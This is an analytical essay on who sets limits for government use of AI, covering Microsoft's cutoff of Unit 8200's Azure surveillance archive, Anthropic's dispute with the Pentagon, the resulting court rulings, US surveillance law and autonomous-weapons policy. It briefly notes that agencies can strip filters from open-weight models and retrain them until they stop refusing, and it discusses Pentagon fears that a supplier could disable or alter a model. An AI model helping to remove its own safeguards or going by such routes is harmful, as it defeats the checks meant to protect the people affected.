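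On August 6 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had been using Microsoft Azure since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian worked with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints a later Guardian article, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a data center in the Netherlands. Officers could replay and analyze the calls of an entire population. Intelligence sources also said the unit used the recordings to prepare airstrikes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

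Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's account, but kept its promise not to look at customers' content, so the investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. These supported parts of the account, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled specific subscriptions belonging to a unit of the defense ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

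According to the newspaper, the program violated Microsoft's prohibition for about three years. One internal review missed the breach, and Microsoft found it only after journalists had described it. This was partly Microsoft's own choice, because it ran the servers, unlike Anthropic, but declined to look inside the files. It had a good reason, since few customers would trust a cloud company that reads their data whenever a newspaper makes an accusation, but the same privacy also protects surveillance agencies.

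Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's cutoff. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did no operational damage, though they would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported in May 2026 that defense units had since shifted large parts of their computing to Amazon and Google. Both companies had agreed to build data centers inside Israel, partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft continued to sell the defense ministry other products, including Office and Windows.

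The withdrawal at least ended Microsoft's contribution to a program that the company had concluded violated its terms. The unit had reportedly turned to Azure because its own infrastructure could not store so many calls, so losing the service must have caused some inconvenience. There is no evidence, however, that the surveillance ended.

Berger (2025) argues in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that the episode proves private companies now hold a "kill switch" over some state surveillance, while courts and officials are reluctant to restrain security agencies. Berger also warns that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cutoffs become common. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune that it was remarkable to see "a company, not a government" dictating terms to a state at war. Whether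 a company should have this power is a separate question from whether it works. The cutoff restricted one supplier's services but has not been shown to affect the surveillance program itself.

Microsoft has since tried to catch such problems earlier. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter review before the company signs national security contracts and describes a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These changes are sensible because employees may know what a project is for even when the company cannot read the data, but they don't stop a customer from taking the same data elsewhere.

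### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

After the Google deal, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Using several vendors is ordinary good procurement, and it also lets officials send a task that one company forbids to another that allows it.

Companies could make their limits more effective by adopting the same ones. OpenAI says that several other developers generally share its red lines, and it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to those developers too. Common limits would help only to the extent that every capable supplier kept to them, and each company would have a commercial reason to offer looser terms.

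A company with a much better model has more leverage until a competitor catches up, because an agency that badly wants that model has to take the company's terms more seriously. In April 2026, weeks after the government had banned Anthropic's products, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited by the District Court, the NSA was already deploying it.

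The only thing Anthropic could still withhold from a customer running Claude Gov is the next version of the model, and developers of open-weight models lack even that leverage. They publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, so anyone can download and run each new version without permission. An agency can run the model on its own servers without the developer knowing, much as Microsoft cannot see how customers use software on their own machines. A license may forbid surveillance or military use, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and then take a government to court. The agency can also leave out any filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

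How much a company's refusal to sell its model limits a government depends on the task. Linking purchased location records to names and habits does not require the best model, and an agency can tolerate some mistakes if it only wants a list of people to look at more closely. An open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier would probably be good enough for that kind of surveillance, even if every company refused to sell. Reliability matters more for an autonomous weapon, because one that misidentifies its target kills the wrong person. A refusal by the leading companies could therefore delay such a weapon for as long as their models remain more reliable than the alternatives.

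## Whether a company may refuse lawful government uses

If a few companies can delay an autonomous weapon by refusing to supply the model for it, they have some power over national defense. President Trump thinks they should have none. In the post that banned Anthropic's products, he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The argument behind this view is short:

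1. Decisions about force and surveillance belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A company that restricts how the state uses its model makes such a decision.
3. Companies should therefore not impose these restrictions.

The argument excludes only the company from setting limits. It is no reason to prefer the president over Congress, since voters elect both, and it fails if either premise is false.

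### Declining to sell and selling with conditions

The second premise looks false if declining a sale is not a form of governing. Citizens cannot choose which laws bind them, but the Pentagon can respond to a refusal by buying another model or building its own. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts that companies may choose their customers and terms. But he adds that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly.

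The comparison is persuasive because selling with conditions differs from not selling. If Lockheed declines to build a fighter, the air force plans without it, but if Lockheed sells the fighter with a list of forbidden missions, commanders will build their plans around it and may discover during a war that they need one of those missions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, raises the same objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses.

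Still, a buyer who knows the conditions in advance can reject them. If Lockheed offered an F-35 with a list of forbidden missions, the Pentagon should refuse to buy it. The comparison gives the Pentagon a strong reason to turn down Anthropic's terms, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to offer them. Rozenshtein ends up close to this position. He writes that "neither side gets to conscript the other" and that Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can find another vendor.

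A use restriction determines what one company's product will do, but it determines what the state will do only if the state cannot get the product elsewhere. The premise that a use restriction is a decision about force or surveillance is therefore too strong as it stands.

### What the maker knows

Companies also commonly limit how their products are used for safety reasons. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load without being accused of taking over the air force's role. Amodei described Anthropic's restrictions as limits of this kind. In a January 15, 2026 email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the Pentagon that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic made a similar argument about surveillance, warning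 that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended."

One reply is that knowing where a product fails entitles its maker to warn the customer, but not to decide for them. A pilot who knows an aircraft's maximum load may exceed it in an emergency, and the commander who orders the flight weighs that risk against others that the manufacturer knows nothing about. The Pentagon also has knowledge that Anthropic lacks, because it tests each Claude model with prompts that resemble real operations.

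The argument from expertise therefore holds only as long as the maker knows of a defect that the customer's tests are likely to miss. A company that objects to surveillance working as intended has to appeal to conscience instead. Not wanting to take part is a respectable reason to decline a sale, but it gives the company no special authority over anyone else's decision.

### Voters and secret programs

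Governments keep most surveillance programs and targeting methods secret, so voters rarely get to judge them. This weakens the argument that officials should make these decisions because they answer to voters.

Anthropic's refusal gave voters a chance to judge the Pentagon's request, which became public because the talks broke down in the press and Amodei published his reasons. If the company had quietly accepted an "any lawful use" clause, far fewer people would have asked what the law allows.

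But secrecy does not transfer the officials' authority to a company, and Anthropic's executives do not answer to voters. Legislators, judges and inspectors with security clearances are better placed to examine a secret program. The objection seriously weakens the claim that the executive branch should decide alone. It also shows that a company's public refusal can be a useful warning, but not that the company should write the rules.

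### The same refusal under another president

Rozenshtein thinks that siding with Anthropic against the Trump administration is too easy, because many readers distrust the administration and share the company's worries. He asks them to imagine that a more ordinary president in 2029 wants to use AI to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law, and that xAI refuses to support that work. He suggests that the president should be able to drop xAI in that case. The example is plausible because the current administration has put xAI's model Grok on classified Pentagon networks and in the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

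A defender of Anthropic could answer that its refusal protects people's rights while xAI's would undermine them. That may be true, but this argument makes the right to refuse depend on whether the company has good values, and someone would have to judge that. Even Anthropic's two restrictions are debatable. Rozenshtein points out that intelligence agencies may need AI to find genuine threats in public information, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties among civilians and soldiers.

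It is more consistent to let both companies refuse and both presidents go elsewhere. A civil rights office that relied on Grok might then have to suspend some of its work, but only temporarily if there are other suppliers.

The reversal supports a president's power to change suppliers, which is much narrower than the power to punish them. Rozenshtein himself called the threatened designation disproportionate and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A president whom supporters of the designation dislike might also use it against a company that refused to work on a program those supporters oppose.

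### When a refusal becomes a veto

All this assumes that the government can buy from another company. If several companies sell similar models, the Pentagon loses some time and money when one refuses. If only one company has a model good enough for the task, that company can decide whether the task gets done, at least until a competitor catches up.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was partly dependent on Anthropic. Hegseth claimed to have plenty of other vendors, but the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. The long transition and the threat suggest that the Pentagon had no ready substitute. Anthropic probably had something like a temporary veto over the tasks that only Claude could do, although it never tried to cut off service.

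Integration makes a supplier harder to replace, even when rivals have equally good models. Defense contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government or had used it to create those products. Replacing the model means retesting the products and perhaps redesigning them. Trade associations told the District Court that the measures against Anthropic had left their members' "workflows thrown into disarray", which suggests that the model was widely used.

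The Pentagon depends on its supplier for updates, so the supplier could put pressure on it by withholding them. The pressure would build slowly, because the Pentagon could keep running the Claude model it already had while an adversary's models improved.

Governments can reduce all three kinds of dependence by keeping models replaceable, and a state that fails to do so is partly responsible for the veto it complains about. The argument against company limits is strongest when one company is so far ahead of the others that these precautions cannot help. That company would then be deciding a question for the whole country through its usage policy, which would be hard to describe as a mere choice of customers. The government might respond by compelling the company to sell, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. He never carried out the threat, so neither court that heard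 Anthropic's case had to decide whether he could.

### Two lawsuits over two statutes

The Pentagon did much more than switch to another supplier, and Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, and Congress requires challenges to an exclusion under one of them, section 4713, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged everything else in the District Court in California, including the designation under section 3252, Trump's order to all federal agencies, and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with the company.

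On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

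### The August ruling in California

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She began with the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had publicly debated how the state should use AI, a matter of obvious public concern.

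Lin inferred the government's motive largely from its own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had complained in his memorandum about the company's conduct in the press. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was unpersuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and was still negotiating over them when it punished the company.

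She also reasoned that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved Anthropic, since the government said it feared the company would secretly change future models whatever the contract allowed. This step is weaker, because a company that accepted the terms would have given the Pentagon less reason to fear that it would sabotage a model to get its way.

Lin next found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. By labeling the company a security risk and barring it from federal work, the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for contracts. It therefore owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless there was an emergency, and it had shown none. Given that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the technical mistake behind Michael's main fear, that the company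 could disable Claude during an operation. The government had stopped defending that claim by the time of the ruling.

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms," so stubborn bargaining does not make a supplier a potential saboteur. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although department rules assigned the job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

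Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action. But she held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. The injunction would not require any agency to buy Claude.

### The September ruling and the word "manipulate"

On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but the 2018 wording is broader:

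| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

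Much depends on the meaning of "manipulate". In a broad sense, a supplier manipulates a product whenever it controls how the product works, whether openly or secretly and whatever its intentions, so training a model to refuse requests would count. The majority found ample support for a risk covered by the statute. It cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and described how the company trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. It also cited the government requests that Claude had refused, and a dispute over an overseas operation that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

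The narrower reading relies on the other items in the list, since sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are all hostile acts. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. If "manipulate" covered every way of controlling a product, Congress would have had little reason to mention sabotage separately. Rozenshtein argued in February that both statutes target hostile acts and that an open license restriction is "categorically different". He wrote that the government had by then issued only one order under the 2018 act, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

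In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress used "any person" and "manipulate" where the older statute has "an adversary" and "subvert". But this broad reading seems to have no clear limit, since every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and would therefore pose the same kind of risk. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but those findings protect a supplier only if courts examine them closely. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess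 Hegseth at all.

The restrictions in dispute also differed from the ones the court emphasized. Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual, so they did not change how Claude behaved. The Pentagon could reasonably worry that a company with such strong views would train them into its next model. Lin's response was that the Pentagon controls which models it installs. The two courts considered different dangers. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude and found none, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that Claude might not do what the Pentagon wanted.

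Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the action against Anthropic and therefore did not reach the free speech claim, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the hearing, she had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

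### Speech or refusal

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In the passages that Reason quotes, Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a large contract in 2025. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

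The timing doesn't show whether the punishment was for the refusal or for the public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both. The January essay is good evidence for the majority's view, since it was criticism without a final refusal and brought no punishment. Michael's complaints about the press are harder to explain on that view, because he had no need to bring up the press if only the contract mattered.

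The courts were also judging different measures. A supplier's refusal to accept a contract term can plausibly explain why the Pentagon would exclude that supplier from its own systems, but it explains much less well why the supplier would be barred from the Treasury or from selling software to a defense contractor's accounting department.

On due process, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 allows the secretary to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Lin had found no urgency in the case before her. She had cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that faulted the procedure the Pentagon used to label Hesai, a Chinese technology firm, a "Chinese military company".

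### The appeals and what the courts left open

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might count.

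The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule such rulings.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal her final ruling. The two decisions can coexist in the meantime because the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing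 the wider bans.

Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so her ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's restrictions. The D.C. Circuit came closer when it held that the secretary's responsibility included balancing the risks of a new technology. But it was deciding whose products the Pentagon may exclude, and it did not rule on how the Pentagon may use the others. Neither court was asked to decide whether an agency may use a model to analyze millions of purchased records or let one fire a weapon.

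Both rulings leave a company free to refuse and the Pentagon free to stop buying. They differ over what else the government may do to a company that refuses, which affects how much that freedom is worth in practice. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller company facing such a loss might accept any terms. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, it will only regain the right to compete for the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon can still insist on "any lawful use" from whichever company it chooses.

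## Executive discretion and the meaning of "any lawful use"

An "any lawful use" clause leaves the limits on a model's use to the law instead of the contract. What it permits therefore depends on what American law forbids and who interprets that law. Federal law forbids less surveillance than most people would guess and has no general ban on autonomous weapons. Many of the remaining rules are ones the executive branch wrote to govern itself.

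### The January and June memoranda

The Pentagon issued its AI strategy and two related memoranda on January 9, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors, describes the three documents as a plan to put AI first and move at wartime speed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Hegseth placed the "any lawful use" instruction under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He gave the department's buyers 180 days to write the clause into their contracts.

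The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. It meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth thus removed the suppliers' limits and let officials waive many of the department's own.

His memorandum covered only the Pentagon. In March the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would let civilian agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role. It does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Trump instead told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can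 block the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

Claude Gov already met most of this standard because Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. OpenAI's arrangement meets it less well because the company runs filters in the cloud and can update them. If a filter blocked a lawful request during an operation, OpenAI would have done what Trump told agencies to prevent, although the Pentagon could respond that it knew about the filters and approved them.

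### Surveillance that the law allows

"Lawful" excludes a good deal. Federal agents generally need a court order to listen to an American's calls or read their private messages, and a phone company may not simply hand its customers' records to the government. These protections have gaps when an agency gets its data from someone else.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, which usually means the government needs a warrant. In the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they have given to a business, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a man's bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the phone numbers a man had dialed. The Court reasoned that both men had accepted the risk that the business would pass the information on. Phone apps now give businesses far more information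 about a person than any bank had in 1976.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records from his wireless carriers, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. They reasoned that the records reveal almost everywhere a person has been, and that carrying a phone is hardly a voluntary disclosure. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider collection techniques involving national security.

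Location data came before the Court again in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police served Google with a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the devices that were near a given place at a given time. This kind of search is closer to what a frontier model could do with bulk records, because the police start with a place and work back to people they had no reason to suspect. In both cases, though, the government compelled a company to hand over records. When an agency buys similar records from a data broker, its lawyers can argue that it has not searched anyone because it has not compelled anyone.

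Government lawyers have argued that agencies do not need a warrant for data they buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it had bought. The National Security Agency later confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic, though not its content. The Pentagon's intelligence chief wrote that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that anyone else could buy.

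There is some sense in this, since it would be strange if advertisers and foreign spies could buy records that American analysts could not. But an advertiser can't put anyone in prison, and the reasoning in *Carpenter* was largely about how much the records reveal, which is the same whether an agency demands or buys them. A court could extend the decision to purchases. Unless one does, government lawyers have a respectable argument that agencies can treat as the law.

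The Defense Intelligence Agency also told Wyden that its staff had searched Americans' location data only five times in two and a half years. Each search required internal permission, but the agency can relax its own rule, and a model could then examine everyone in the data. The Fourth Amendment would offer little further protection, because courts have mostly applied it to how the government obtains information rather than to what it does with information it lawfully holds.

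Public posts have even weaker protection, since people cannot expect privacy in what they have shown to the world. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it makes exceptions for authorized law enforcement and for anything a statute expressly permits. The Pentagon's intelligence rules treat information as "publicly available" if the public can buy it, so a purchased location history falls in the same category as a newspaper article.

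According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for contract language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. The refusal does not prove that the Pentagon planned such collection, because large customers often resist setting any precedent. But the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause on commercially acquired data only days later, so it evidently did not oppose all limits in this area.

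### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

No general federal statute forbids the armed forces from building or using autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Pentagon policy does not forbid it either, contrary to several news reports. The law of war still applies to every attack, but the US government does not read it as requiring a person to choose each target.

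The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own without anyone approving each strike. In 2018 the government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

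The directive's procedures are more demanding. The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon must repeat the tests. A weapon built around a frontier model would presumably need new tests with every new version of the model, which could mean every few months.

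Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. They are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering, who is currently Emil Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations. Before the armed forces can field one of these weapons, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

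This is a serious process on paper, but outsiders cannot tell how it works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials declined to identify any weapon that had gone through it. They may have had good military reasons, but as a result voters cannot know whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer probably falls into the last group, even if the officer approves nearly everything it proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it would also add many ordinary analytical tools to the workload of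 the three reviewing officials.

All this makes OpenAI's weapons clause weaker than it looks. The clause bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy "requires human control". But the directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service explicitly states does not mean manual control of the weapon. On a strict reading, the clause may prohibit very little even under the 2023 rules. OpenAI could argue that "human control" meant whatever human involvement the directive requires, and a court might agree, but better drafting would have made that argument unnecessary.

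### Who decides what is lawful

A government lawyer will usually decide whether a use is lawful. Each agency has a general counsel, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settles difficult questions for the whole executive branch, often in opinions it does not publish. For example, government lawyers approved the wiretapping program that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, well before any court considered it.

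These lawyers have some independence. They have professional reputations to protect, and officials who ignore their advice may face prosecution under a later administration. But their client is the executive, they normally hear only its side, and nobody argues before them for the people whose records an agency wants to analyze.

A court can correct them only if somebody sues, and the person suing must show a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), journalists, lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance statute because they believed the government was probably intercepting their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that any interception had happened or was certain to happen soon. Someone whose purchased records pass through a model would have the same difficulty,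 because the agency does not notify them and has no duty to.

Criminal trials give courts a better chance to review the government's use of a model, because defendants can challenge the evidence against them, as they did in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. But an intelligence agency may never use its analysis in a trial, and a prosecutor may be able to prove the case with other evidence that the analysis helped to find. The supplier is in no position to sue either if, like Anthropic, it cannot see how its customer uses the model.

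Trump's June memorandum bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This adds little protection, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited and a senior official can authorize surveillance that is lawful. The memorandum also states, as is standard in presidential directives, that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a person harmed by a breach would have to rely on another law.

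This arrangement fails Pettit's test, under which power must be subject to effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Executive lawyers do apply rules, and an agency that follows their advice is not acting on a whim. But the people affected often don't know how the lawyers have read those rules, and the same branch of government supplies the rule, the interpretation and the analyst.

### The case for executive discretion

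The case for leaving these decisions to the executive is nevertheless strong. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist No. 70* (1788) that one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. A military that must wait for a legislature before it changes how it uses a drone may lose to one that does not have to. The Internet Governance Project, which is largely sympathetic to Anthropic, reports that AI-enabled systems in Ukraine have engaged targets at three to four times the previous rate. If an enemy gains an advantage like that, following a rule from the year before may lead to deaths.

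Secrecy matters because an adversary who reads a published list of forbidden uses also learns what the United States will not do. The executive also has most of the relevant expertise. Its officers know which errors a commander can tolerate and its engineers test the models, while few members of Congress have staff with either skill.

A single chain of command also makes it easier to assign blame. In the June memorandum, Trump describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out missions. On this view, if the Pentagon misuses a model, the secretary answers to the president and the president answers to the voters. This is a fair answer to Bovens's problem of many hands, because someone is responsible no matter who made the mistake.

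But the need for speed justifies executive discretion during an operation much better than it justifies discretion over the standing rules. The Defense Department had time to write Directive 3000.09, which stayed in force for a decade before its main revision. Congress could have written a similar rule at the same pace and left commanders free to act within it. Officers and engineers have expertise that justifies giving them a large part in drafting the rules, but they can provide it by testifying to a committee. An unbroken chain of command helps voters only when they learn what the people at the bottom of it did.

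Technical change is a better reason for discretion. A statute about the reliability of AI models could be out of date within a year, and the Pentagon can amend a directive much faster than Congress can amend an act. Trump ordered the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year for this reason. The argument applies more to weapons than to surveillance, because whether the government may compile a file on every citizen does not depend on how reliable the models are.

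### Jackson's three categories

The Constitution also limits how far these arguments can go. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting the supply of weapons. The mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman had claimed to act as commander-in-chief, and he had a plausible emergency. But five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize industries in labor disputes and had decided against it.

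Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that lawyers now cite more often than the Court's own. He divided presidential action into three categories:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and can rely only on whatever independent powers the Constitution provides.
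3. When the action conflicts with what Congress has decided, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Much of the government's use of frontier models probably belongs in the second category or, on a generous reading, the first. Congress pays for the Pentagon's AI programs and has not told the Pentagon which uses to avoid. It also has not barred federal agencies as a whole from buying Americans' data.

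Congress has legislated on autonomous weapons three times since 2023, each time requiring only information. The secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, report each year on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, and disclose waivers under the directive. A government lawyer could cite the lack of limits in these laws as evidence that Congress accepts the executive's authority. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) would give that argument some support, because the Supreme Court relied partly on Congress's long acquiescence when it upheld a president's power to suspend claims against Iran.

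Officials planning the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters, are preparing for the possibility that Congress will not act. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command of this kind requires statutory authorization. The project's leaders set a December 31 deadline for conferring with Congress about the powers they want. They added that if no legislation follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." This may be proper, since a secretary can reorganize a good deal under existing law, but it also means that Congress could not stop the project just by doing nothing.

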